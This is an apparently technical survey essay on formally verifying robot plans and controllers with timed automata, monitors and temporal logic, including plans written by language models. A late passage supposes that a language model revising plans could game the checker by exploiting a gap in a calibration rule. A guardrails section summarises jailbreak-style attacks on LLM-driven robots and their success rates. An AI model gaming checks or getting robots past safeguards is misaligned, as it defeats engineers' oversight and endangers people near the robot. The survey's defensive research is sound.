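*Constructing Behavior Trees from Temporal Plans for Robotic Applications* (Zapf, Roveri and colleagues, 2024) describes how to turn a plan with fixed times into such a network, and then the network into a behavior tree. A behavior tree is a tree of tasks and conditions that the robot's software visits repeatedly, checking whether a task has succeeded, failed or is still running. An action can then start when the events it depends on have happened, not just because its scheduled time has arrived. The method is part of PlanSys2, a planning system for ROS 2, and Zapf and colleagues tested it on real robots.

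The previous conversion in PlanSys2 could start actions at the wrong time if one action had to happen between the start and end of another. Platform constraints often require this. For example, a pick has to happen while the camera is on.

A simple temporal network assumes that the dispatcher can choose the time of every event, but the dispatcher cannot choose when a drive ends. In 1999, Vidal and Fargier formalized the property a plan needs in this case. A plan is *dynamically controllable* if the robot can choose the times it controls, using only what it has observed so far, and meet every time limit no matter how long the actions with uncontrollable durations take.

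The earlier fetch plan with a drive of 30 to 45 seconds has this property if the robot may pause for up to four seconds before the pick, but not if the pick has to start on arrival.

### A rover controller from a timed game

In 2011, Orlandini, Finzi and colleagues, in *Generating Controllers for Flexible Plan Execution*, showed how to test a plan for dynamic controllability and obtain a controller from the same computation. Their case study comes from a project for the European Space Agency. A planetary rover has to drive to several places, point its cameras with a movable mount, take pictures and send them to an orbiter. It must follow these rules:

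- While the rover drives, the mount must be in its safe position.
- While it takes a picture, it must stand still at the right place with the mount pointing in the right direction.
- It must send every picture after taking it.
- While it sends a picture, it must stand still and the orbiter must be visible.

The planner produces a timeline for each component, with a range for each duration. A drive, for example, takes 10 to 30 seconds. The rover decides when to start an activity, but not when it ends. Orlandini and colleagues translate the plan into three groups of timed automata:

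1. One automaton for each planned timeline, which goes through its steps in order.
2. One automaton for each component, which describes how it can behave.
3. An observer with two states, OK and error. It can move to the error state as soon as a component departs from the plan or breaks a rule.

UPPAAL-TIGA then treats the system as a game between the controller and the environment. The controller wins if the observer stays in OK until every timeline ends. If the controller has a winning strategy, the plan is dynamically controllable, and that strategy is used as the controller. The strategy's rules give the next action, or "wait", for each situation that can arise. If the controller has no winning strategy, the tool returns one for the environment, which shows an engineer how the plan can fail.

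The table shows how many seconds planning and controller synthesis took when the end of each activity could vary by up to 20 seconds. A communication window is a period when the orbiter is visible.

| Pictures | Planning, 1 window | Controller, 1 window | Planning, 3 windows | Controller, 3 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 15 | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 186 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
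| 4 | 2.9 | 410 | 27 | 23 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 923 | 252 | 117 |

Adding windows made planning harder but synthesis easier. Orlandini and colleagues explain that an easy planning problem has few constraints, so the plan leaves many times open, and UPPAAL-TIGA has to consider all of them. For five pictures and one window, synthesis took over 15 minutes for a plan covering only 550 seconds, so a rover that had to replan during this mission would spend longer computing than driving. For one or two pictures, synthesis usually added little time, which suggests planning a short way ahead and repeating the process.

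The largest of these controllers had 6,188 rules and took up 39 megabytes. During the run, the rover only has to look up the right rule, so it can react quickly. UPPAAL-TIGA can also compute the fastest controller, but in this case that took 42 minutes and reduced the average duration only from 542 to 531 seconds.

These durations come from 20 simulated runs per case, with random times drawn from the ranges in the model. Such a simulation cannot show that a real drive sometimes takes 35 seconds when the model allows at most 30. The controller has no rule for such a drive, so the robot needs another way to detect it.

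### What a monitor can detect, and when

A runtime monitor is a program that compares the events of a run with the requirements during the run. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) explains that the monitor can report that a requirement holds, or that the run has violated it, only if nothing that happens later could change this. Otherwise the verdict stays open. The paper uses metric interval temporal logic, a version of MTL whose formulas a program can translate into timed automata and run alongside the robot.

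A violation may become unavoidable before a monitor can report it. Suppose the robot arrives at second 40 with its camera off. It has to start the pick within four seconds and keep the camera running throughout. As before, the camera warms up in more than two but less than four seconds.

| Second, with the camera still off | Can the robot still meet both requirements? | Verdict from the formulas alone |
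|---|---|---|
| 40 | yes, if it boots the camera now | open |
| 41 | only if the warm-up takes at most 3 seconds | open |
| 42 | no, the camera would be ready too late | open |
| just after 44 | no | violated |

The monitor can report a violation at second 44 at the earliest, two seconds after the robot's last chance to succeed. To be certain of success, the robot has to act at second 40. A monitor is therefore useful for stopping the robot or recording a fault, but the controller has to prevent the fault.

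A monitor that includes the camera's automaton can give its verdict at second 42 because it can rule out a warm-up of two seconds or less. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) develops this idea, representing assumptions about the system as a timed automaton and implementing the monitor on top of UPPAAL. Its experiments show that assumptions can lead to earlier verdicts. Assumptions can also allow conclusions about events that no sensor observes. If an assumption is wrong, the verdict may be wrong too. For example, a camera that sometimes warms up in 1.5 seconds would cause a false alarm at second 42.

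A pick that fails to start produces no event, so a monitor that runs only when an event arrives would never detect the failure. The monitor also needs a timer, and on ROS 2 that timer may run late.

Time stamps can also be inexact. If they are accurate to 0.1 seconds, a pick stamped 43.95 may have started before or after second 44, so the monitor can't give a definite verdict. The 2024 work on assumptions allows for such uncertain times. The work on communication delays covers messages with unknown delays. Some verdicts are correct whatever the delay. For instance, if the monitor receives the report of the pick at second 43, the pick must have started in time.

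Monitoring is pointless for some requirements. For example, no finite record can prove whether a robot will keep returning to its charger forever. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) shows how an algorithm can recognize such requirements. It also adds to the open verdict the minimum wait before a definite verdict is possible. If the robot arrives at second 40 and has to send a status message between two and four seconds later, no definite verdict is possible before second 42, so there is no need to check the monitor sooner.

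### What replanning does to a proof

When a run departs from the model, the robot can compute a new plan. The proof for the old plan covers only runs that follow that plan, so the new plan needs its own proof, which must start from the robot's current state.

This state includes the clock readings. The camera in the fetch example switches itself off after 30 seconds, so if it has been running for 25 seconds, it has five left. A planner that records only the state *running* and sets the clock to zero would plan as if the camera had another 30 seconds.

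Requirements that began in the past are easier to overlook. Suppose the robot replans ten seconds into its drive, with e_goto, s_pick and e_pick still to come. The until-chain that keeps the camera off for most of the drive starts with s_goto. If the algorithm of Viehmann and colleagues received only the remaining actions, it would find no s_goto and not apply the chain, so the new schedule could boot the camera at once. The solution is to pass it the whole plan with the past times fixed, as Viehmann's thesis does when an action is late.

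The robot also keeps moving while it computes. If replanning takes two seconds, the new plan has to start from the state the robot will be in two seconds later, and the robot needs something safe to do until then. The proof for the first plan also does not imply that a second plan exists.

Even if every new plan comes with a correct proof, the whole run can break a requirement. For example, each plan might end with a trip to the charger, but if a new order always arrives first and makes the robot replan, the robot never recharges. A deadline that replanning cannot move, such as "recharge by three o'clock", would prevent this, provided the robot accepts only orders that still let it meet the deadline.

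## Can plans written by language models be checked this way?

Viehmann and colleagues' method accepts any sequence of actions, so the plan could also come from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. Robotics researchers use these models as planners because people can then describe a task in ordinary words.

The theorems about the method would still hold, because they do not depend on where the plan comes from. But a language model, unlike a planner, does not guarantee that every action is possible when its turn comes or that the plan reaches its goal.

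Suppose the robot is at m1 and has to fetch o1 from m2, but the language model omits the drive and writes only s_pick(o1), e_pick(o1). The transformation does not use the positions of the robot and the object, so it could produce a schedule in which the camera boots at second 0 and the pick runs from second 3 to second 18. The gripper would close on nothing at m1, but the schedule satisfies every constraint on the camera and on the length of a pick. Hofmann proves that the automaton for a plan accepts only executions of that plan, so the method preserves the plan even when it is wrong.

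Wrong names are a problem too. If the language model writes "grasp" where the constraints refer to "pick", no until-chain applies, so nothing requires the camera to be on.

Checking such a plan therefore involves three jobs: confirming that it achieves its goal, confirming that the hardware can carry it out in time, and translating safety rules from words into formulas. The transformation checks only the timing.

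### Does the plan reach its goal?

A program can check whether a plan reaches its goal if it has a formal description of the actions. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 200 planning problems, such as stacking blocks or tightening nuts. Each problem had an extra safety rule, for example that one nut must be tightened before another. A verifier simulated every plan and stopped at the first error. The right-hand column of the table shows results for a much smaller model that Xu and colleagues trained for these tasks, using the verifier's results as feedback.

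| Result (% of plans) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Trained Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable, or unknown action or object | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| Impossible action | 73.0 | 55.5 | 22.0 |
| Broken safety rule | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Goal not reached | 0.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Valid plan | 26.5 | 31.0 | 76.0 |

Most of the bad plans contain an impossible action, like the pick at m1, which the transformation would not detect. The low numbers for broken safety rules are misleading because the verifier tests the rules only if every action in the plan is possible. All the models had to write their plans without reasoning first, so the two large models can probably do better.

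The choice of training examples strongly affected how often plans broke safety rules. When Xu and colleagues trained a small model on plans for problems without safety rules, 80 percent of the plans that reached the goal broke a rule. When they used only problems in which the rule forbids the original plan, the share fell to 0.8 percent.

They also tried two of their trained planners on a desktop robot arm that stacks blocks, with 30 trials each. The arm carried out a plan only if the verifier had accepted it. The verifier accepted 17 plans from one planner, and the arm completed 13 of them. It accepted 19 from the other, and the arm completed 14. When the arm failed to complete an accepted plan, it had placed a block inaccurately or could not reach the top of the stack. The safety rules in this study concern only the order of events and which things the robot may use, not clock times.

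### Safety checks between the model and the robot

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a system called RoboGuard for cases where somebody deliberately tries to make a robot do harm. It has two stages:

1. A separate language model receives a few general rules, such as not to hurt anyone, along with a description of the robot and its current map. It turns the rules into formulas about this particular place, for example that the robot must never drive to the region where a person is standing. This model does not receive the user's request, so the user cannot directly influence it.
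2. An ordinary algorithm turns the formulas into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot carries it out. If not, the algorithm replaces it with behavior that does.

The formulas are in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can forbid a region or require one action before another. LTL cannot express clock times, so a formula cannot limit a stay to ten seconds.

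Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, with GPT-4o as the planner. They prove that the final plan always satisfies the generated formulas, so the remaining failures come from formulas that are missing or wrong. In some tests, the language model that writes the formulas had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. In one experiment, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent when that model did not reason step by step.

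*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that also checks the robot's recent actions. A language model that can interpret images writes small checks in Python, and the guard runs them before each action. Some checks concern the current situation, such as whether there is a fork in the microwave the robot is about to switch on. Others concern earlier actions, such as a rule that the robot must turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on.

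| Study | Robot | Time in the rules | Harmful requests carried out, without and with the check | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues | simulated | order only | 92.3% → 2.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Clearpath Jackal | order only | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| *RoboSafe* | simulated household robot | number of steps | 84.1% → 4.8% | 96.2% → 89.0% |

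The two studies used different requests, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The figures of 92.3 and 100 percent are for prompts optimized to get past the planner's own safeguards. When the researchers asked directly for something harmful, the simulated planner complied 1.3 percent of the time, even without RoboGuard.

The tests on the real Jackal were small, with 35 harmful requests and ten legitimate tasks. If RoboGuard failed 2.3 percent of the time, as in the simulation, there would still be a 44 percent chance of seeing no failures in 35 attempts. A guard that wrongly blocked one legitimate task in ten would still let all ten through about a third of the time. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the check leaves legitimate tasks unaffected.

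A guard can also look safe because it blocks most tasks. With one of the older guards in the *RoboSafe* experiments, the robot carried out 7.6 percent of the harmful tasks but completed only 24 percent of the legitimate ones.

Longer tasks remained difficult. With the new guard, the share of safe plans for tasks with rules about earlier actions rose from 10 percent to only 36.7 percent. Counting steps is a poor substitute for measuring time. If the two steps after turning on the stove are drives like the one in the fetch plan, the stove can stay on for almost a minute and a half. The guard also stopped a physical myCobot arm in two dangerous tasks, but this was a demonstration and gives no failure rate.

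Another option is to prevent the language model from writing a forbidden plan. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes one such system, SELP, which translates safety rules into LTL and uses the resulting automaton to restrict the model's output as it writes. In short drone simulations, 95.2 percent of SELP's results were safe, compared with 37.6 percent for GPT-4 without the restriction.

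### From words to formulas

All these checks depend on having the right formulas. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models translate English into LTL correctly. They generated 1,475 formulas, described each one in four ways, and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula.

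When the prompt included a few examples, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 69 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 67 percent of the time. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and many were more complex than a typical safety rule. Simpler wording did not necessarily help, however. Claude's accuracy was only 48 percent when Bayat and colleagues rephrased requirements as instructions to a robot moving between colored regions.

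The steps after the translation were much more reliable. The software found a controller for 97 percent of the correctly translated instructions it supported, and every one of these controllers satisfied its formula.

Clock times make translation harder. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied signal temporal logic (STL), which has time limits like those of MTL but makes statements about measured quantities, such as "the altitude is above 3,048 meters". On the paper's new benchmark, only 26 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's formulas for English requirements passed an automatic comparison, and 22 percent of GPT-5.4's did. This comparison was too strict, because it rejected correct formulas that used a different name for the same quantity. Human judges, who checked a sample of 100, accepted 53 percent of Claude's formulas. A small model that Ye and colleagues had trained to use a calculator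 and a unit converter also reached 53 percent.

They examined 75 of GPT-5.4's wrong formulas and found mistakes with numbers or units in 26 of them. But a time limit can also be wrong when its number is right. One requirement in the study concerns an antenna that takes 120 seconds to point at its target. Throughout this time, its pitch angle has to remain below 1.2 degrees. Whenever the angle goes above 0.8 degrees, the antenna has 15 seconds to bring it back below 0.5. The trained model put one bracket in the wrong place:

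```
intended:    G_[0,120]( pitch < 1.2  ∧  (pitch > 0.8 ⊃ F_[0,15] pitch < 0.5) )
translated:  G_[0,120]( pitch < 1.2 )  ∧  (pitch > 0.8 ⊃ F_[0,15] pitch < 0.5)
```

In the intended formula, the 15-second limit applies throughout the maneuver. In the translation, it applies only if the pitch is already above 0.8 degrees at second 0. Suppose the pitch starts at 0.3 degrees, rises to 1.0 at second 40 and stays there until the end. The antenna then misses the 15-second limit by more than a minute, but the translated formula is still true. A model checker would correctly prove that this run satisfies the translated formula, and would therefore approve a run that violates the intended requirement.

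Sometimes the sentence to be translated is ambiguous. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". This could mean that the robot must avoid A in any case, or only if it goes to C. A robot that drives through A to reach B violates the first reading but satisfies the second. Their method therefore returns several formulas for an ambiguous sentence and lets the user choose.

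Bayat and colleagues ask the user to confirm the formula after a program has translated it back into English with fixed rules. This can catch many mistakes, but it might not catch the misplaced bracket, because both antenna formulas would sound almost the same in English. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how much the confirmation helps. Showing people example runs, as Fushimi and colleagues suggest, would probably be more useful, because anyone who saw the antenna stay at 1.0 degrees for 80 seconds would notice that something was wrong.

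Many translation errors make a rule too weak. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) lists the errors in a set of failed translations. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the robot or device violated the requirement, and in 32 cases part of the requirement was missing. Experts also make such mistakes, as the gap in Hofmann and Lakemeyer's calibration rule shows.

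Translation is also becoming faster and more energy-efficient. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces free text generation with a series of questions with fixed answers. The translator is at least as accurate as the best language models that can run locally, and needs as little as a tenth of the time and energy. However, it produces only LTL, so it cannot express a 15-second limit. For formulas with clock times, Ye and colleagues consider their own system a drafting assistant whose output an expert has to review.

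### The missing combination

No published study appears to have checked a language model's plans against a timed model of the robot's hardware. The closest work covers parts of the problem:

- Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, use a language model to translate commands into STL, with clock times. A filter then tests whether the vehicle can physically move as required, and reports which part of the command is impossible.
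- *T3 Planner* (2025) describes a system that gives a robot's waypoints times, checks them against an STL formula and changes the times if the check fails. It models the robot's motion, but not states such as a camera warming up.
- *UPPAAi* (2026) connects language models to UPPAAL to help engineers build and check timed automata, and *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) uses them to write UPPAAL queries with time limits. Neither checks a robot plan that a language model wrote.

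The methods could in principle be combined. A verifier like the one in Xu and colleagues' study could first check the plan's actions and goal, and the transformation could then add the platform actions and times. Engineers can write the rules for the camera and the arm once for each robot, so those rules would not need automatic translation. Only rules that users add later would risk being mistranslated.

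Revising rejected plans would be harder. The transformation doesn't show why a plan has no valid schedule, so the language model would have to revise it by trial and error. Even when Xu and colleagues gave their trained models the verifier's explanation, up to three rounds of revision raised the share of valid plans by only 3.5 to 6 percentage points. Each new plan would also need another timing check, which took about 42 seconds for the logistics robot with all six components.

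A language model that keeps revising its plan until it passes the check can also exploit gaps in the rules. The original calibration rule, for example, allows a pick with an uncalibrated arm after a ten-second wait, so the model might add the wait instead of a calibration step.

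## What do the proofs guarantee about a physical robot?

Every theorem so far is about a mathematical model. "The camera runs throughout every pick" is a statement about the runs of an automaton, and it applies to a real camera only if several other things are true as well. The full argument is:

1. In the model, the plan or controller satisfies the constraints.
2. The model includes everything the real platform can do.
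3. The constraints express what the engineers meant.
4. The robot starts in the state that the model assumes, and the model includes every object that matters.
5. Actions have their modeled effects, and the sensors report them correctly.
6. Clocks are exact, and the robot reacts without delay.
7. The software that computed the result has no errors that affect it.

Therefore, the real robot satisfies the requirement.

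The theorems establish only the first premise. Some of the other premises overlap, since a drifting clock is also a behavior the model leaves out, but engineers have to test them in different ways.

### The model, the constraints and the tools

A platform model can allow behavior that the hardware never shows. If a method checks every run, this only makes the plan more cautious than necessary, for example when the model allows a camera warm-up of five seconds but the real camera never needs more than four. The extra behavior is dangerous for the method of Viehmann and colleagues, because their algorithm picks one run and may pick one that the hardware cannot produce. With a warm-up range of one to five seconds, it could schedule a warm-up of one second even if the real camera always takes longer.

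Using only the longest warm-up time in the model does not fully solve this problem. Suppose the model camera always takes four seconds to warm up. If it starts booting at second 0, it runs from second 4 to second 34, so the algorithm may schedule a pick from second 14 to second 34. But a real camera that is ready at second 2.5 switches itself off at second 32.5, before the pick ends.

A model can also leave out behavior. Panjkovic and colleagues assume that the platform obeys every command in the plan, but a real command can get lost on its way to the camera. An engineer could model a lost command by giving the boot command a second transition that leaves the camera off. The method would then probably reject every fixed plan that needs the camera, because such a plan cannot react when the camera fails to boot.

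Constraints can have gaps. For example, a robot can satisfy the original calibration rule by waiting ten seconds instead of calibrating its arm. A model checker can help find such gaps. The engineer uses it to search for a run that meets all the constraints but reaches an unwanted state, such as picking with an uncalibrated arm. For the original calibration rule, it would find the run in which the robot waits. This method works only for unwanted states that somebody has thought of.

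Hofmann and Lakemeyer require a finite set of objects and a completely known initial state. After a crash, the control software may not have a record of whether the arm is calibrated or how long the camera has been running. A start-up routine can restore a known state by resetting every component and waiting until any cooling periods are over. If someone puts a new workpiece on the table, the old proof does not cover a program that picks it up, so the robot needs a new computation.

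The proofs also depend on the software. Panjkovic and colleagues prove their algorithm correct assuming that the planner and the model checker are sound. A claim about every run is as hard to inspect as a claim that no run exists, so a certificate is useful here too. The certificate can be an *inductive invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and is false in every bad state. A small independent program can check these three properties without repeating the search that found the invariant.

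### An automaton that is safe only with perfect clocks

All clocks in a timed automaton run at exactly the same rate, and a transition can happen the moment its guard becomes true. Real clocks run slightly fast or slow, and a computer reads them at intervals and takes time to react. Anuj Puri showed in 1998 that a model can be safe with ideal clocks but become unsafe even if the clocks drift by an arbitrarily small amount, as *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability* (2010) explains.

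*Robust Safety of Timed Automata* (De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with only two clocks. The automaton is abstract, but we can read it as a robot that alternates between measuring a distance and taking an image. Clock x measures the time since the last image, and clock y the time since the last measurement.

```
measured  --- image    (guard x ≤ 2, reset x)   --->  imaged
imaged    --- measure  (guard y ≥ 2, reset y)   --->  measured
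imaged    --- no-op    (guard x = 0 and y ≥ 2)  --->  error
start: measured, with x = 1 and y = 0
```

Images are at most two seconds apart, and measurements are at least two seconds apart. The error state is reachable if the latest measurement is at least two seconds old when the robot takes an image.

With perfect clocks, this never happens. At the start, the robot has just measured, and its last image is one second old. It has to take the next image within one second, so the measurement is at most one second old by then. The next measurement comes at least two seconds after the previous one, and therefore at least one second after the image. The robot is then in the same position as at the start, or a safer one, so the same limit holds in every round. This leaves a full second to spare each time the robot takes an image.

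Suppose that each guard can be wrong by up to Δ seconds. Images can then be 2 + Δ seconds apart, while measurements can be only 2 − Δ seconds apart. In every round, the measurement can move 2Δ closer to the image before it, which leaves a longer gap before the next image. At the k-th image, the measurement can be 1 + (2k − 1)Δ seconds old. The table lists this age for Δ = 0.01.

| Image | Oldest possible measurement, perfect clocks (s) | Oldest possible measurement, Δ = 0.01 (s) |
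|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 25 | 1 | 1.49 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.99 |

The guard y ≥ 2 can also be wrong by 0.01 seconds, so the automaton can reach the error state at the 50th image, after about 100 seconds. Any error greater than zero eventually lets it reach that state. With an error of 0.001 seconds, it takes 500 images, or about 17 minutes.

Clock drift has the same effect. Suppose the clock for images runs slow by 50 parts per million, a plausible error for an ordinary quartz clock, and the clock for measurements runs fast by the same amount. The gap then grows by about 0.0002 seconds per round and uses up the full second after 5,000 rounds, or less than three hours. Clocks that count the ticks of the same oscillator drift together, which removes this effect, but late reactions can still add up.

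The automaton becomes robust with a small change, which is to make the error state require a measurement at least three seconds old. The system then stays safe for every Δ below a third of a second. The measurement can be at most 2 + Δ seconds old at an image. The guard x = 0 can be late by another Δ, and the error requires an age of at least 3 − Δ, so the error state is unreachable as long as 2 + 2Δ < 3 − Δ. An ordinary model checker would report both versions as safe, although only the changed one is robust.

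### How much error can a system tolerate?

De Wulf and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton stays safe for *some* positive error. They assume that every clock has an upper limit and that every cycle resets every clock. The algorithm comes from Puri, although they had to correct one of Puri's lemmas and fill in several proofs.

The algorithm works with regions, the groups of clock values introduced earlier. If a run can touch the edge of a region that lies on a cycle, the algorithm treats the whole region as reachable, because small errors can carry the run through it over many rounds. In the example, an ideal run can return to *measured* with x = 1 and y = 0. This point is on the edge of the region where x is between 0 and 1, so the algorithm adds that region and then finds the path to the error state.

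The algorithm needs the complete graph of regions, which De Wulf and colleagues acknowledge makes it unusable in practice. Bouyer, Markey and Sankur (2013) report in *Robustness in Timed Automata* that the problem is in theory no harder than ordinary reachability, but that nobody had yet developed efficient symbolic algorithms for it. If the engineer can name a specific error, such as 0.05 seconds, it is simpler to widen every guard by that amount and run an ordinary model checker.

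The right amount depends on the computer. De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin studied this in 2005 for a program that repeats a simple loop: it reads the clock, checks which guards are true, and carries out one of the possible transitions. Suppose each pass through the loop takes at most L, the clock updates at least every P, and it does not drift. The program is then safe if the model is safe with its guards widened by some

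Δ > 3L + 4P

With a 10-millisecond loop and a clock that updates every millisecond, Δ must exceed 34 milliseconds, which the robust version of the example easily tolerates. With a 100-millisecond loop and a clock that updates every 10 milliseconds, Δ must exceed 340 milliseconds. This is just over the limit of a third of a second, so the formula gives no guarantee.

Bouyer and colleagues point out that with this approach, a system that is correct on one processor remains correct on a faster one. But this depends on how the software schedules its work. In the earlier ROS 2 example, a task that finished two milliseconds early delayed the stop task by 48 milliseconds. ROS 2 does not follow the simple loop, so engineers cannot apply the formula to it without a separate argument.

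### Plans with no room for error

None of the methods for adapting, controlling or finding plans in the earlier sections checks whether its result still holds when clocks drift or reactions come late. The designer of Hofmann and Lakemeyer's controller sets how finely it can measure time, but this only limits which numbers can appear in its guards. The controller still assumes exact clock readings.

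A method that looks for one good run has to narrow the time windows in the guards, because widening them would give the algorithm more runs to choose from. Bouyer and colleagues call this *shrinking*. If a component accepts a signal only between times l and u, the controller aims for the interval from l + δ to u − δ, so an error of up to δ does no harm.

Some plans have no window to shrink. In the camera example with a drive of exactly 30 seconds, second 26 was the only boot time that worked for every possible warm-up. The method of Panjkovic and colleagues accepts this plan because it checks every run of the platform only with the boot command received at exactly second 26.

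Their algorithm already computes most of what a stricter check would need, because its formula ψ describes a whole set of safe command times. It could look for times that stay in this set even when every command is up to, say, 0.1 seconds early or late, instead of picking any time from the set. In the camera example it would find none, and the engineer would know that the plan is too fragile. This check would cover late commands but not drifting clocks inside the platform.

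Constraints that demand exact times, such as the 10 seconds without image matching in Hofmann's logistics experiments, cause the same problem. No real robot can meet them, so the engineer has to decide how much deviation is acceptable and write an interval instead, such as 9.8 to 10.2 seconds.

A finite plan can accumulate only a finite number of errors, so small enough errors are harmless if every time limit in the plan leaves some slack. The greater danger is a controller that repeats a cycle for hours, as in the example with images and measurements.

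For such controllers, Bouyer and colleagues describe games in which an opponent can shift every delay the controller chooses by up to δ. In one version, the guard must hold for every possible shift, which suits a hard limit, such as a component that ignores late signals. In the other, the guard must hold only for the delay the controller intended, but the controller's later decisions must cope with the shift. This suits a task that nominally takes 10 seconds but may take slightly more or less. *Controller Synthesis in Timed Büchi Automata* (2024) extends this work to automata that combine exact guards with transitions whose timing can be wrong.

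### Commands that take effect late

A delay can also be much longer than a clock error. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) studies controllers whose actions take effect some time after the decision, for instance because of slow computations, network delays or the inertia of a motor.

In their example, a box on a conveyor belt passes through four positions and spends 8 to 10 seconds at each. A piston has to kick it off the belt at the fourth. The controller cannot kick immediately, but it can schedule a kick for 13 or 22 seconds later. Suppose the controller makes this choice when the box arrives at the second position.

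| Time at each position | Box reaches the fourth position | Box leaves it | Certain to be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 s | after 16 to 20 s | after 24 to 30 s | from 20 to 24 s |
| 6 to 10 s | after 12 to 20 s | after 18 to 30 s | never |

In the first case, a kick scheduled for 22 seconds later always hits the box. In the second, two boxes with the same history so far can arrive so far apart that one would leave before the other arrived, and Larsen and Zimmermann report that no strategy works. An ordinary controller without the delay could wait until the box reaches the piston, so it would succeed in both cases.

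The proofs show that no algorithm can solve every timed game with delayed actions if the number of scheduled actions waiting to happen has no limit. With a limit, the game becomes an ordinary timed game that tools like UPPAAL can solve, although the computing time may grow doubly exponentially. A limit is realistic for most robots, since a camera or gripper rarely needs a long queue of commands. However, the controller chooses each delay from a fixed list, so the model does not directly cover a network whose delays vary unpredictably.

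### Noisy sensors and unreliable actions

A timed model can include a failed grasp as an environment action if the robot always notices the failure. The case where the robot cannot be sure what happened is harder. Hofmann's thesis treats it in a separate framework, based on joint work with Vaishak Belle, in which actions and sensors have error probabilities and the robot has degrees of belief about the world.

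The example is a robot in front of a wall. In the abstract description, the action goto(far) always takes it far from the wall. In the detailed description, the robot moves one unit at a time, a move may fail because the robot is stuck, and its sensor is noisy. A handwritten mapping translates goto(far) into a program of moves and measurements. The robot starts at distance 3, and after one move it cannot tell whether it is at distance 3 or 4. It continues until it knows it is at distance 5, which counts as "far".

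Hofmann defines when two such descriptions match. If they do, a statement is true after an abstract program runs exactly when its translation is true after the detailed program runs. A planner can then ignore the noise, and the detailed program handles it during execution. The guarantee holds only if the real world follows the laws in the robot's model, including the error probabilities.

This result does not combine directly with the timed methods, for two reasons. First, it concerns what is true when a program ends, not how long the program takes. Suppose a grasp takes 20 seconds and succeeds nine times out of ten, independently of earlier attempts. Three attempts will all fail with a probability of one in a thousand, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees success. To guarantee a deadline, the model must include a limit on the attempts and a rule for what the robot does after the last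 failure.

The second reason is that Hofmann's proof does not allow actions to overlap. Suppose one abstract action consists of the detailed steps a₁ and a₂, and another of b₁ and b₂. The abstract program can perform the two actions in either order, but the detailed program could also perform a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, which matches neither. Hofmann mentions that the robot could finish each action before it starts the next. But then a camera could not boot during a drive, and the timed methods are meant to allow that kind of overlap. The thesis treats timing and noise in separate chapters, and its list of future work does not include combining them.

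### What each method proves

The table compares the main methods. Every method with clock times also assumes exact clocks, correct software and a platform model that fits the hardware.

| Method | What it proves | For which runs | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viehmann and colleagues, adapting a plan | The schedule satisfies the constraints | One run | The algorithm can choose the time of every event |
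| Hofmann and Lakemeyer, controller for a program | The robot satisfies the constraints and keeps the program's effects | All complete, finite runs | Finite set of objects, known start, no time in the program, separate symbols for program and platform |
| Hofmann and Schupp, controller for a program with clocks | The robot satisfies the MTL formula | All complete, finite runs | Finite set of objects, known start, platform actions included in the program |
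| Orlandini and colleagues, controller for a flexible plan | The rover follows the plan and breaks no rule | All runs with durations in the given ranges | The rover observes when each activity ends |
| *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* | The plan reaches its goal, and the platform can carry it out safely | All platform runs up to a maximum length | The maximum length is high enough, and the platform obeys each command at its exact time |
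| Panjkovic and colleagues | The same, and optionally safety after the plan ends | All platform runs | The platform obeys each command at its exact time |
| Hofmann and Claßen, strategy without clocks | The robot satisfies requirements about the order of events | All runs that follow the strategy | The robot can observe the facts its choices depend on |
| Hofmann, abstraction of noisy programs | Abstract and detailed programs lead to matching results | All executions that end | Correct error probabilities, no overlapping actions, no clock times |

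A stronger result in the second column is not always more useful. A proof about all runs helps little if the real camera often takes longer to warm up than the model allows, and a proof about one run may be enough for a robot that can pause whenever an event is late, as golog++ does.

### From a proof to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The numbered argument at the start of this section could be part of a safety case.

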